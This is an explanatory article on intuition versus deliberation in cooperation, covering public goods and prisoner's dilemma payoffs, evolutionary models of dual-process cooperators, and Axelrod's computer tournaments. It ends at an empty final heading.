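# Intuitive rules and payoff reasoning in cooperation: when each leads to better joint results

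## Two ways of deciding whether to cooperate

In economics and psychology, cooperation means giving something up so that a group is better off. Capraro (2019), in *The dual-process approach to human sociality*, a review of the field, adds that two or more people face this choice at the same time. Everyday examples are keeping a shared kitchen clean and doing a fair share of a joint project. Often the situation is a social dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if none do.

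In a social dilemma, people can follow a simple rule from daily life, such as "do your share", without considering what they will gain this time. They can also compare the payoffs in the particular situation. Researchers disagree about which approach produces more cooperation. The dispute took its present form in 2012, when David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak published ten studies of quick and slow decisions in games played for money.

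### The public goods game

In a public goods game, players choose how much money to put in a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and shares out equally. In several of the main experiments, four strangers receive $4 each and decide how much to contribute without knowing what the others do. The experimenter then doubles the pot and gives each player a quarter of it, whether or not that player contributed.

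If each player either gives everything or keeps everything, five outcomes are possible:

| Players who contribute $4 | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $4 | $16 |
| 1 | $2 | $6 | $20 |
| 2 | $4 | $8 | $24 |
| 3 | $6 | $10 | $28 |
| 4 | $8 | – | $32 |

When all four players contribute, the pot of $16 becomes $32 and everyone leaves with $8. If one player free rides by keeping their $4, the other three put in $12, which becomes $24, and each of the four receives $6 from the pot. The free rider then leaves with $10, more than if everyone had contributed, while the others leave with $6 each.

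Each extra dollar in the pot becomes two dollars, of which the giver gets 50 cents back. The giver loses 50 cents and the other three players gain $1.50 between them, so the joint payoff, meaning the sum of what all players earn, rises by one dollar. If *g* is one player's contribution and *G* is the total from all four, that player earns 4 − *g* + 0.5*G*, and the group earns 16 + *G*. So any experimental condition that raises total contributions in this game also raises the joint payoff by the same number of dollars, though this is not true of every game.

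The conflict between player and group depends on the multiplier. Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, in *Strong, Bold, and Kind*, state that a contributed dollar must return less than a dollar to the giver and more than a dollar to the group. With four players, any multiplier between one and four meets this condition. Rand and Kraft-Todd (2014), in *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality*, ran the game with 40 cents per player and a multiplier of two for some participants and six for others. At six, each contributed cent returns 1.5 cents to the giver, so giving everything is best for both the player and the group.

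### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

The prisoner's dilemma reduces the conflict to two players and two options. A player who cooperates loses *c* and gives the partner a larger benefit *b*. A player who doesn't cooperate, which game theorists call defecting, loses nothing and gives nothing.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you earn *b* − *c* | you earn −*c* |
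| **You defect** | you earn *b* | you earn 0 |

Cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the partner *b*. A player is therefore better off by *c* when defecting, whatever the partner does, but each act of cooperation adds *b* − *c* to the joint payoff. If the cost is $1 and the benefit is $3, two cooperators gain $2 each and two defectors gain nothing. The public goods game has the same structure with more players. Each dollar contributed has a net cost of 50 cents to the contributor and gives the others a total of $1.50.

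All of this assumes a one-shot game, which strangers play once with no later consequences. In a repeated game, the same players meet again, so a player's choice can affect how the other treats them later. If each round is followed by another with probability *w*, and the partner cooperates until cheated and never afterwards, steady cooperation earns *b* − *c* per round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. Cheating at once earns *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whenever *w* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one in three with the figures above.

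Repetition can lead a selfish player to cooperate, but doesn't guarantee it. Against a partner who always defects, cooperating loses money however long the game lasts. Similarly, Rand and Kraft-Todd argue that in daily life, people surrounded by defectors do best by defecting too, even when others could return a favour.

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, a pooled analysis of experiments on this question, distinguishes "pure" from "strategic" cooperation. Cooperation is pure when it has few future consequences, so that it is not in a person's self-interest, and strategic when it can maximise the cooperator's own payoff. A gift to an anonymous stranger in a one-shot game is pure. A favour to a colleague who will remember it may be strategic, although the two acts can look the same to an observer and may feel the same to the person doing them.

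### Rules, reasoning and speed

A heuristic is a simple rule that ignores part of the available information. A social heuristic is one for dealing with other people, such as returning favours, dividing things equally, or doing what most others do. Deliberation means thinking about the particular situation, which is slower and takes more effort. It can include explicitly comparing payoffs like those in the tables above.

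Psychologists usually describe the contrast with dual-process theories, in which choices result from the interplay of intuitive and deliberative thinking. Capraro adopts Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich's version, in which rapid, autonomous Type 1 processes supply a default response. Type 2 processes, which depend heavily on working memory and on thinking through hypothetical cases, can replace that response.

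Speed is not part of either definition. Capraro treats it as a "typical correlate", meaning that intuitive responses tend to be fast but a fast response need not be intuitive. Someone who settled years ago, after much thought, never to give money to strangers can decide in two seconds. A strong preference for one option also makes for a quick choice, because there is little to weigh up. Isler, Gächter and colleagues (2021), in *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, note that researchers now read fast decisions both as signs of intuition and as signs of low conflict, and that correlations alone may not separate the two. Rand and Kraft-Todd, who defend the idea that intuition favours cooperation, agree that response times are a poor proxy for it. They want experiments that change how people decide instead of only timing their decisions.

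Those experiments may not capture first reactions. A participant who must answer within ten seconds of seeing the decision screen may already have thought about the instructions for a minute, as Capraro points out, and even five or ten seconds is long for a first reaction.

A slow answer also does not show that the person calculated payoffs. They may have reread the instructions or hesitated between two attractive options. Some people think hard about what is fair and never look at the payoffs. Others deliberate and conclude that people should always do their share. A careful decision to follow that rule may lead to the same contribution as an unthinking habit.

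Many people who try to calculate the payoffs get them wrong. After the decision, Rand and Kraft-Todd asked their 963 participants which contribution would earn them the most. In the ordinary dilemma, 20% answered incorrectly, compared with 41% when the multiplier was six and giving everything was the most profitable choice. Perhaps these participants also had a rule about such games, that giving must cost the giver something.

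A player who reasons about payoffs can also use the same payoff table to work out what is best for "me" or what is best for "us". Isler and colleagues tested these two kinds of understanding separately in 3,653 people who played one-shot public goods games with an endowment of ten tokens. In the ordinary version, where players start with their own tokens and choose how many to give, 75% could identify the best choice for the group, but only 44% could identify the best choice for themselves. Across all the games in the study, people who understood which choice was best for themselves contributed slightly less than those who did not (6.1 tokens against 6.6). People who understood which choice was best for the group contributed more than those who did not (7.0 tokens against 5.1). These are correlations, and generous people may look more closely at the group's total, but the results still count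 against the assumption that understanding the payoffs must make people selfish.

### Two rival accounts

According to the social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand and several colleagues put forward, people learn to cooperate by habit because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. Most people deal repeatedly with the same family, colleagues and neighbours, reputations spread, and others can punish a cheat. When people meet an anonymous stranger once in a laboratory, their first response is therefore to cooperate. Deliberation then adjusts this response to the situation, and in a one-shot dilemma it moves people towards keeping the money. Rand and Kraft-Todd call the initial response an overgeneralisation.

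Capraro turns this into a formal rule for any one-shot game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Capraro proposes that people acting on intuition play an equilibrium of the game's real-life counterpart, which may be a repeated game, while people who deliberate play an equilibrium of the one-shot game itself. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma but never of the one-shot version, so deliberation should lower cooperation in the one-shot version.

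The hypothesis does not imply that deliberation is always harmful, because thinking about one's own payoff gives a reason to cooperate when cooperation is strategic. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* predicts that deliberation undermines pure cooperation but not strategic cooperation. In lecture slides, Rand (2016) goes further and predicts that deliberation supports strategic cooperation.

Rand and Kraft-Todd used the multiplier of six to test whether thinking no longer reduces giving once the conflict of interest is removed. As the hypothesis predicts, participants who had to decide within ten seconds gave about as much as those who had to wait at least ten seconds. This result alone is weak support, because the time limits made no overall difference in the ordinary dilemma either. The expected difference between the two games appeared only among participants who were new to such experiments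 and also trusted the people around them.

In the self-control account, by contrast, the first impulse is selfish, and cooperating takes restraint. Martinsson, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2012), in *Reconciling pro-social vs. selfish behavior*, compare the situation to that of a dieter who wants a cream cake but thinks it better not to eat it. Similarly, greed may tempt a generally public-spirited citizen to underreport income to the tax office, even though the citizen would choose to cooperate on reflection.

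Kocher and colleagues build a model of this in two stages. First, a person either notices a conflict between impulse and better judgment or does not. Someone who notices none contributes nothing, and the matter ends there. A person who does notice chooses a contribution that maximises

*U* = *u*(*π*) − *k* − *s*.

The term *u*(*π*) is the value of the person's own earnings, and *k* is the discomfort of giving more or less than others. *k* equals (*β*/2)(*m* − *g*)², where *m* is the average contribution of the others, *g* is the person's own, and *β* measures how much the difference bothers that person. The last term, *s*, is the effort of resisting the selfish option, which is smaller for people with more willpower. Strong-willed people therefore come closer to matching what others give. But *k* is lowest when *g* equals *m*, so nobody in the model has a reason to give more than the average,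 and if the others give nothing, even someone with perfect self-control gives nothing.

The account's proponents draw their evidence mostly from personality measures. In Kocher and colleagues' laboratory experiment, players who reported a conflict contributed more if they had scored high on self-control. In the 2012 study, researchers tried to change whether people noticed a conflict. The 146 participants, students in Medellín, Colombia, divided 15,000 pesos between themselves and the Red Cross. Before deciding, some saw a calendar without lines between the days, which should make a single choice look like one of many. Others saw a calendar with a grid that set the day apart, and the rest saw no calendar. Average donations hardly differed between the groups. Participants with more self-control donated more only in the group that saw the unlined calendar, where the researchers expected people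 to notice the conflict.

Donating to a charity is not quite cooperation, because the donor gets nothing back from a common pot. Martinsson, Myrseth and Wollbrant (2014), in *Social dilemmas*, later found the same pattern in a public goods game. Neither experiment assigned people a level of self-control, so people with good self-control may differ from others in many ways that also affect giving.

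The two accounts thus make opposite predictions about a simple experiment in which some people play a one-shot public goods game under time pressure and others have to wait before deciding. The social heuristics hypothesis predicts that the hurried group will contribute more and earn more in total, while the self-control account predicts that the group that waited will. The evidence does not settle which is right. Kvarven's later pooled analysis, *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, found no compelling evidence that intuition favours cooperation, and Isler and colleagues think that each account may fit a different kind of dilemma. There is less disagreement about strategic cooperation, because a person who resists a quick gain for the sake of later rewards is both exercising self-control and calculating well.

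### What counts as a better decision

A way of deciding can help by one standard and do harm by another. If one player gives the full $4 out of habit while the other three keep theirs, that player's own payoff is $2 instead of $4, but the four players' joint payoff is $20 instead of $16.

The rival accounts differ as much about players' values as about their impulses, so they also differ about which decisions are mistakes by the player's own values. Isler and colleagues explain that the social heuristics hypothesis combines cooperative intuitions with selfish preferences, so a person who gives in a one-shot game has made a mistake that more thought would correct. The self-control account fits people with selfish intuitions and cooperative preferences, who make a mistake when they keep the money and would correct it with more thought.

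Most people's preferences seem to be conditional. In the experiments that Kocher and colleagues survey, about half of the players or more are conditional cooperators, who give more when they expect others to give more. Another 20 to 30% are free riders, who give nothing. A conditional cooperator who gives $4 in a group with three free riders raises the joint payoff but may regret giving. The same person may also regret keeping the money when everyone else gave, even though doing so pays $10, the most a player can earn in the game.

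Joint payoff is also an incomplete measure, because it doesn't include how the players divide the total or how their choices affect anyone else. Two firms that keep to a secret price agreement, for example, are cooperating at their customers' expense. But experimenters can measure joint payoff in dollars, whereas they have to infer a player's values from questionnaires or from choices in other games.

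## Evolutionary models of when a cooperative habit pays

People with the cooperative habit described by the social heuristics hypothesis might do worse than people who decide in other ways. Someone who never cooperated would avoid the sacrifice each favour requires, and someone who was selfish by default and cooperated only after reasoning about it would never give by mistake. Bear and Rand (2016) built a mathematical model in which these ways of deciding compete.

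In the evolutionary model, simulated players meet in pairs, and each has a fixed way of deciding. Ways of deciding that earn higher payoffs become more common, either because successful players have more offspring or because others copy them. Only a player's own payoff counts, so the model does not reward players for helping the group.

### Two games and two ways to decide

Each encounter is one of two games. With probability 1 − *p* it is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with cost *c* and benefit *b* as before. With probability *p* the encounter has later consequences, for instance because the same two players will meet again or because others will hear how they behaved. A repeated game is the simplest example, and the name will do for all of them here. Two cooperators still earn *b* − *c* each, but cheating a cooperator brings no profit:

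| Repeated game | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you earn *b* − *c* | you earn 0 |
| **You defect** | you earn 0 | you earn 0 |

Mosleh and Rand (2018), in *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, derive the same payoffs from an infinitely repeated game. Cooperating in this game means playing tit-for-tat, that is, cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Against a partner who always defects, a tit-for-tat player loses *c* in the first round and then stops cooperating. That loss and the defector's gain from the first round both average to zero over infinitely many rounds.

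A player who acts on intuition cannot tell which game it is and so makes the same choice in both. Deliberating lets a player find out which game it is and choose accordingly, but unlike intuition, it subtracts from their payoff. The amount subtracted represents the time and attention that thinking takes from other things. It varies randomly between encounters, with every value from 0 to *d* equally likely. Each player deliberates only when this amount is no more than their limit *T*, so they deliberate in a share *T*/*d* of their encounters and lose an average of *T*/2 each time.

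Suppose a player cooperates on intuition, and so do their partners. In a repeated game, deliberating gains this player nothing, because cooperating was already the best choice. In a one-shot game, it lets them defect and save *c*. Before paying to deliberate, the player knows only that a share 1 − *p* of games are one-shot, so the average saving is

*T* = *c*(1 − *p*),

and deliberating at any higher cost loses money. The benefit *b* does not appear in the formula, because the partner's choice determines whether the player receives it. As repeated games become more common there is less to save, and the player deliberates less often. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, who restate the model and extend it, call this player a dual-process cooperator.

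### Which strategies last

A strategy is stable if, once everyone uses it, a newcomer with any other strategy earns less. Suppose everyone is a dual-process cooperator and a newcomer considers defecting on intuition instead. In repeated games the newcomer's partners always cooperate, so defecting loses *b* − *c* in a share *p* of encounters. In one-shot games it saves *c* in a share 1 − *p*. Cooperating is the better habit if

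*p*(*b* − *c*) > *c*(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > *c*/*b*.

If the benefit is four times the cost, more than a quarter of encounters must be repeated games to sustain the cooperative habit. The condition has the same form as the one for steady cooperation within a single repeated game, but here *p* is the share of all a player's encounters that are repeated games. A high *p* can sustain the habit even in one-round encounters.

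Always defecting without deliberating is also stable, whatever the value of *p*. In a population of defectors, a newcomer who cooperates loses *c* in every one-shot game and gains nothing in repeated games, because both players must cooperate for either to gain. Deliberating doesn't help, since knowing that a game is repeated brings no gain when the partner will defect.

So when *p* is greater than *c*/*b*, a population could settle into either pattern. The model predicts which one using risk dominance. A strategy is risk-dominant if it earns more than the other in a population divided equally between the two. With *b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *d* = 1, dual-process cooperation is risk-dominant when *p* is greater than 0.3028. Bear and colleagues also simulated populations with random mutations, and the results agreed closely with these calculations.

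When 28% of encounters are repeated, only one of the two conditions holds. A population of dual-process cooperators would be stable, and its members would earn about 1.19 per encounter, while members of a population of defectors would earn nothing. But in a population split evenly between the two, defectors do better because they collect *b* from cooperators in one-shot games. The population may therefore end up defecting, which leaves everyone worse off, even though cooperation would have been stable once established.

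### What deliberation costs the group

Now let 60% of encounters be repeated games, with the same *b*, *c* and *d*. Dual-process cooperators will pay up to *T* = 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 to deliberate, so they deliberate in 40% of encounters. In a population made up only of such players, the average payoff per encounter has three parts:

| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated games, where both always cooperate | 0.6 × 3 | 1.80 |
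| One-shot games, where each cooperates 60% of the time | 0.4 × 0.6 × 3 | 0.72 |
| Cost of deliberating | 0.4 × 0.2 | −0.08 |
| **Average payoff** | | **2.44** |

Each player would earn 3 if everyone cooperated without ever deliberating, and 0 if everyone defected. The whole gain over defection comes from the cooperative habit, and deliberation reduces the payoff the habit could have produced by 0.56.

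Each player still has a reason to deliberate, because a player in this population who stopped deliberating and always cooperated would earn 2.36, which is 0.08 less than the others. But deliberation makes a player defect in 40% of one-shot games, and each defection deprives a partner of 4, so partners lose an average of 0.4 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.64, eight times what the player gains. The decision to deliberate is therefore itself a social dilemma. A population that always cooperated without thinking would not last either, because the first player to deliberate in it would earn 3.08.

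Dual-process cooperators each earn *c*(*b* − *c*/2)(1 − *p*)²/*d* less than they would under full cooperation, provided *T* is no greater than *d*. The loss grows with the square of the share of one-shot games, so it is small when nearly all games are repeated. At *p* = 0.9, players earn 2.97 out of a possible 3. The loss is larger when the maximum cost of deliberating, *d*, is lower. When 60% of games are repeated, lowering *d* from 1 to 0.5 makes players deliberate twice as often and reduces their average payoff from 2.44 to 1.88.

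Always deliberating can also be a stable strategy when *d*, the payoff given up to deliberate, is small enough. Bear and colleagues rule this out in their extended model by assuming that *d* is greater than *p*(*b* − *c*), but the example with *p* = 0.6 does not meet this condition. The habit of cooperating could still spread in that example, because players who always deliberated would earn 1.3 each, while a dual-process cooperator who joined them would earn 1.48.

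### Deliberation that makes mistakes

In the basic model, deliberation always identifies the game correctly. Real people can think hard and still misjudge whether they will meet someone again, so Bear and colleagues let deliberation be correct only with probability *y*.

Mistakes reduce the value of deliberating in two ways. A player who mistakes a one-shot game for a repeated one cooperates, as they would have without deliberating, so the effort is wasted. A player who mistakes a repeated game for a one-shot one defects and loses *b* − *c*. With *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, a player loses three times as much by wrongly defecting as by wrongly cooperating.

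Before this model, Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) used the same comparison of errors to explain generosity in one-shot encounters. In this reasoning, which biologists call error management, someone who can never be sure that an encounter is the last one may do best by treating most encounters as if they might be repeated, because a needless favour is a smaller loss than a lost partnership.

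The formulas in the 2017 paper give these results when 60% of games are repeated:

| Accuracy of deliberation | Most a player will pay, *T* | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 | 2.44 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 2.72 |
| 81% or less | 0 | 3.00 |

Players who think less accurately earn higher payoffs because they trust their thinking less and cooperate out of habit more often. Below about 82% accuracy, they stop deliberating and cooperate every time. At 90% accuracy, they do so once three quarters of games are repeated.

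A player who deliberates perfectly can ignore the size of the benefit *b*, but one who might defect by mistake has more to lose when *b* is larger. At 90% accuracy, raising *b* from 4 to 6 lowers *T* from 0.18 to 0.06, so players deliberate less and cooperate more in one-shot games. Bear and colleagues point out that people in experiments give more when the benefit to the partner is greater. That fits the model, but it also fits the simpler idea that people care about how much good they do.

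Their summary also slightly overstates the results by saying that deliberation never lowers cooperation in repeated games, however inaccurate it is. By their own equations, players whose deliberation is 90% accurate defect by mistake in about 2% of repeated games in this example, when they would have cooperated on intuition.

### Intuition that picks up cues

Bear and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that intuition cannot tell which game is being played. People often sense at once whether they are dealing with a colleague or a passer-by. For example, intuition might identify the game correctly three times out of four, while deliberation still always does so.

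Even so, ignoring the cue can be the best policy. When 60% of games are repeated and intuition suggests that a game is one-shot, there is still a one-in-three chance that it is repeated. Cooperating gains 3 if the game is repeated and loses 1 if it is one-shot, so on average it gains more than it loses. Players can therefore evolve to cooperate whatever their intuition suggests, even though they are able to respond to the cue and the model imposes no penalty for doing so.

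If only 40% of games are repeated, the same suspicion of a one-shot game is right more than 80% of the time, and defecting earns more on average. A new strategy, which Bear and colleagues call the dual-process attender, then takes over. It cooperates when the game looks repeated, defects when it looks one-shot, and uses deliberation to check that first impression. When half of all games are repeated, deliberation raises attenders' cooperation in repeated games from 75% to 86% and lowers it in one-shot games from 25% to 14%. After subtracting the cost of deliberation, the effects on the joint payoff nearly cancel out, and players earn about 1.22 with or without deliberation.

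Sharper intuition can help or harm the group. When a fifth of games are repeated, players with blind intuition always defect and earn nothing, while attenders earn 0.77. When two fifths are repeated, players with blind intuition become dual-process cooperators and earn 1.74, while attenders earn 1.06. Attenders earn less here because they defect in most one-shot games and miss some of the gains in repeated games, since their first impressions are sometimes wrong.

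Bear and colleagues apply this to prejudice. People quickly sort others into insiders and outsiders by cues such as accent or skin colour, and they may reject an outsider who would have been a good partner. Deliberation could correct that mistake and lead to more cooperation. Anonymous computer games have almost no such cues, so the model predicts dual-process cooperation, in which deliberation lowers giving in one-shot games and makes no difference in repeated ones. The prejudice example is a conjecture, and Bear and colleagues call for experiments to test it.

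### Selfish first impulses that deliberation corrects

In all these versions, no successful strategy begins with a general impulse to defect and uses deliberation to overcome it, although the self-control account describes people in roughly this way. Jagau and van Veelen (2017), in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, found that this result depends on assuming that every cost of deliberating between 0 and *d* is equally likely, which looks like a technical convenience.

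Suppose everyone defects on intuition but cooperates after discovering that a game is repeated. Deliberating then helps a player only if the partner also deliberates, because a partner who relies on intuition defects. If partners have a limit *T*′, they deliberate in a share *T*′/*d* of encounters, so deliberating is worth *p*(*b* − *c*)*T*′/*d* to the player. This is less than *T*′ as long as *p*(*b* − *c*) is smaller than *d*. Each player then does best by deliberating a little less than the others, so deliberation declines until nobody deliberates and everyone defects.

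With other costs, the decline can stop. Let *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, and let a fifth of games be repeated, which is too few for a cooperative habit to be stable. Suppose that thinking costs 0.1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest of the time, when the player is busy. If partners deliberate whenever it costs 0.1, a player who finds out that a game is repeated and cooperates can expect 3 × 2/3 = 2. Across all games, deliberating is therefore worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 on average, so each player, like their partners, deliberates when it costs 0.1 and defects when it would cost 2. The average payoff is 0.2, compared with 0 if nobody deliberates. Deliberation here benefits both the individual and the group because it replaces a habit of defection.

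An outline of the work in progress (Jagau and van Veelen 2016, *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*) reports that hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, can also have this effect. When most costs cluster around a middle value, a player whose limit is just above the cluster deliberates on most occasions, which gives partners a good reason to do the same. Deliberation costs are probably moderate more often than they are very low or very high, so a hump seems at least as natural an assumption as an even spread. The models contain no measurements that could settle which is more realistic.

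The seminar outline describes another way to avoid deliberation. Bear and Rand treat a whole repeated game as a single choice. If players instead choose round by round, they can learn whether the game is repeated without deliberating, by waiting to see whether another round comes. Jagau and van Veelen found stable populations of players who do this. The 2017 paper also includes strategies in which players choose to stay ignorant, which matter most when partners can see whether a player calculates.

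The successful strategies in these models differ in what deliberation does:

| Strategy | First response | Deliberation in one-shot games | Deliberation in repeated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive defector | defect | never used | never used |
| Intuitive cooperator | cooperate | never used | never used |
| Dual-process cooperator | cooperate | lowers cooperation | no effect if accurate |
| Dual-process attender | follow the cue | lowers cooperation | raises cooperation |
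| Dual-process defector | defect | no effect | raises cooperation |

None of these strategies uses deliberation to cooperate more in one-shot games, so an experiment showing that deliberation increases cooperation in such games would count against the whole family of models. Evidence that it increases cooperation in repeated games would fit two of the strategies.

### Who meets whom

In the models so far, any player can meet any other. Mosleh and Rand placed 100 players on a network in which each played only with its neighbours. At the end of each generation, one randomly chosen player copied a neighbour's strategy, and was more likely to copy neighbours with higher payoffs. The number of neighbours ranged from 2 to 40.

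When players had many neighbours, the results matched those of the original model. With fewer neighbours, dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of *p* and deliberated less. The pattern was similar in three irregular kinds of network, including one in which a few players have very many connections, so the number of neighbours seems to matter more than the exact layout.

Mosleh and Rand attribute the result to clustering. When players copy their neighbours, people with the same strategy end up next to each other, so cooperators mostly meet cooperators. Clustering also makes deliberation less useful. Suppose a fraction *r* of a player's partners share the player's strategy. A strategy that defects more often in one-shot games saves *c* per defection, but those partners also defect more often, which loses the player *rb*. The strategy's advantage therefore shrinks from *c* to *c*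 − *rb* and disappears when *r* reaches *c*/*b*. In the simulations, where *b*/*c* was 4, players with only two neighbours came to cooperate at every value of *p*, even when all games were one-shot. This brought them closer to the maximum joint payoff, partly because clustering made deliberation not worth the effort.

The result depends on how players learn. Mastrandrea, Boncinelli and Bilancini (2023), in *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, kept most of the set-up but replaced copying with trial and error. After each round, every player compared what its own choices had earned and shifted its probabilities by 0.1 towards those that earned more. As before, defection prevailed when repeated games were rare and dual-process cooperation when they were common. But having fewer neighbours now made cooperation harder to establish. With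 two neighbours, cooperation prevailed only when more than half of all games were repeated.

Mastrandrea and colleagues leave the reason open. One possibility is that clusters of cooperators spread when others copy them, but these players copy nobody. They learn from their own results that defecting earns more in a one-shot game, whoever their neighbours are. Players with two neighbours also have very few games per round to learn from, and they often cannot compare two choices because they have tried only one.

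The trial-and-error players would also give up about twice as much payoff to deliberate as the players in Mosleh and Rand's model. This raised cooperation when repeated games were rare, because the players' intuition was then to defect, and lowered it when repeated games were common. One caveat to this comparison is that the paper's payoff table for the repeated game probably contains a misprint. In the table, a player who cheats a cooperator earns *b* instead of nothing. With those payoffs nobody would have a reason to cooperate in repeated games, yet the simulated players learned to do so.

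*Coevolution between the cost of decision and the strategy* (Ohdaira, 2019) uses a simpler network model, in which deciding has a cost but gives players no information about the game. Each of 1,000 players starts with a fixed cost, and players copy both the strategy and the cost of their most successful neighbour. On a regular network, the cost raised the share of cooperators from 77% to 91%, but on a random network it lowered the share from 42% to 33%. Average payoffs moved in the same direction, though the published averages seem to leave out the cost itself. A cost of thinking can therefore change how much players cooperate even when thinking gives them no information, which makes it harder to attribute the effects in the other network models to better information alone.

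### Does the model leave out altruism?

In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, a letter replying to Bear and Rand, Myrseth and Wollbrant argue that the original model cannot show whether cooperation is intuitive because it "precludes survival of altruistic individuals". An altruist would cooperate in a one-shot game even after deliberating. In the model, altruists lose *c* each time they do this and earn less than players who defect after deliberating, so altruists die out. Any one-shot cooperation that remains is a by-product of a habit that is beneficial in other games.

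Myrseth and Wollbrant consider this a fatal flaw because they regard altruism as an established fact about people. They point to people who reward fairness and punish cheating at their own expense, and to brain-imaging research in which reward-processing areas were more active when people gave to charity voluntarily. They conclude that a useful model must have at least one stable outcome in which altruists survive.

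The players in Bear and Rand's original model value only their own payoffs, so deliberation in a one-shot game can only lead them to defect. This matters to the dispute between the two accounts of cooperation because the self-control account credits people with cooperative values. The model shows that a cooperative habit can survive among selfish players, but it can't show that deliberation will make real people more selfish, because that depends on what they want.

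The evidence about emotions is less decisive than the letter suggests. A habit of cooperating has to work through some feeling, and people who enjoy giving may have come to enjoy it because giving usually benefits the giver. Pleasure in giving therefore fits both accounts. Evidence that people still give after they understand that they will get nothing back would be harder to explain with the model.

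Altruism can also evolve in a closely related model. In Mosleh and Rand's networks, players who deliberate and know that a game is one-shot cooperate more when the network is sparse than when it is well connected. They help a neighbour at a cost to themselves, and the strategy survives because the neighbours who benefit tend to share it. So the absence of altruists in the original model may be due more to its assumption that players meet at random than to how it treats intuition and deliberation.

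## Computer tournaments between simple rules and calculating strategies

Real players of a repeated game choose again every round, unlike the players in Bear and Rand's model. They can either follow a fixed rule or try to forecast which move will earn them the most. The political scientist Robert Axelrod compared the two approaches in computer tournaments, which he describes in detail in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

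### Axelrod's two tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists from five disciplines to submit programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each of the 14 entries played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. In each round, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator nothing. Programs were ranked by their average points per game, so outscoring a partner had no value in itself. Two players who always cooperated would each earn 600 points in a game, and two who always defected would each earn 200.

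Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points. It cooperates first, then copies the partner's previous move. It was also the shortest entry, at four lines of code. The longest had 77 lines and finished last of the 14.

Leslie Downing's entry was more calculating. It estimated how often its partner cooperated after it cooperated and after it defected, then chose the move with the best long-term payoff. If the two estimates were similar, the partner was apparently not responding to its moves, so defecting earned more. The program started with both estimates at one half, so it defected in the first two rounds. Many partners retaliated, and it came tenth with 391 points. Axelrod found that the same method would have won by a large margin if it had started with the more optimistic assumption that partners would respond.

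The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for never defecting first, except perhaps in the last few moves. They earned about 600 points with one another. The program Joss played tit for tat but also defected 10% of the time after its partner cooperated. In one game against tit for tat, two of these defections set off so much retaliation that both programs defected in every round after the 25th. Joss finished ahead, by 241 points to 236, but both did badly.

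A more forgiving rule, tit for two tats, defects only after the other player defects twice in a row. It would have won the first tournament, but nobody submitted it, although Axelrod had sent it to the contestants as a sample program. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, which had 62 entries and games of unpredictable length, and it came 24th.

The other entrants had also read Axelrod's report on the first tournament, and some had written programs to exploit forgiving ones. One of these, Tester, defected in the first round and switched to tit for tat if its partner retaliated. Otherwise it soon began defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punished. Two revised versions of Downing's program finished in the bottom half, partly because they also kept cooperating with Tester. Tester and similar programs did poorly too, and tit for tat won again.

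Axelrod then simulated a series of further tournaments in which successful programs became more common. Paul Harrington's program, which sometimes defected first, had come eighth. Its share grew for about 200 generations, but the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too. Axelrod concluded that no rule is best in every environment, though tit for tat did well in many.

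### Own points and joint points

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, object that Axelrod never specified whether success meant the player's own payoff, the joint payoff or the lead over the partner. (Amnon Rapoport had co-written the entry that came sixth.) If Axelrod had ranked programs by how many partners they outscored, tit for tat would have come last, because it defects only in reply to a defection and so can never finish ahead of its partner.

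They also replayed the first tournament with the programs split into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%. Tit for tat often reached the final but did less well there, because the finalists were mostly nice programs whose scores differed by only a few points.

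The number of matches a player wins is a poor measure of cooperation, because it rewards the player for making its partner do worse. In simulations from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper et al., 2017), a program that always defected was among the top three for matches won, but the programs that won the most matches had low total payoffs.

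The joint payoff is more informative, and it can be calculated from the scores that Rapoport and colleagues reprint. These are averages per game for five of the programs:

| Program | Own points | Partner's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 505 | 506 | 1,011 |
| Nydegger | 486 | 514 | 1,000 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500 | 454 | 954 |
| Friedman | 473 | 416 | 889 |
| Downing | 391 | 342 | 733 |

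Tit for tat had the highest joint payoff and the highest individual payoff of any program in the tournament. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned almost as much for itself, but its partners earned about 50 points less per game. Friedman's program never defected first, but once its partner defected, it defected for the rest of the game, which lowered both sides' scores.

### What a single mistake does

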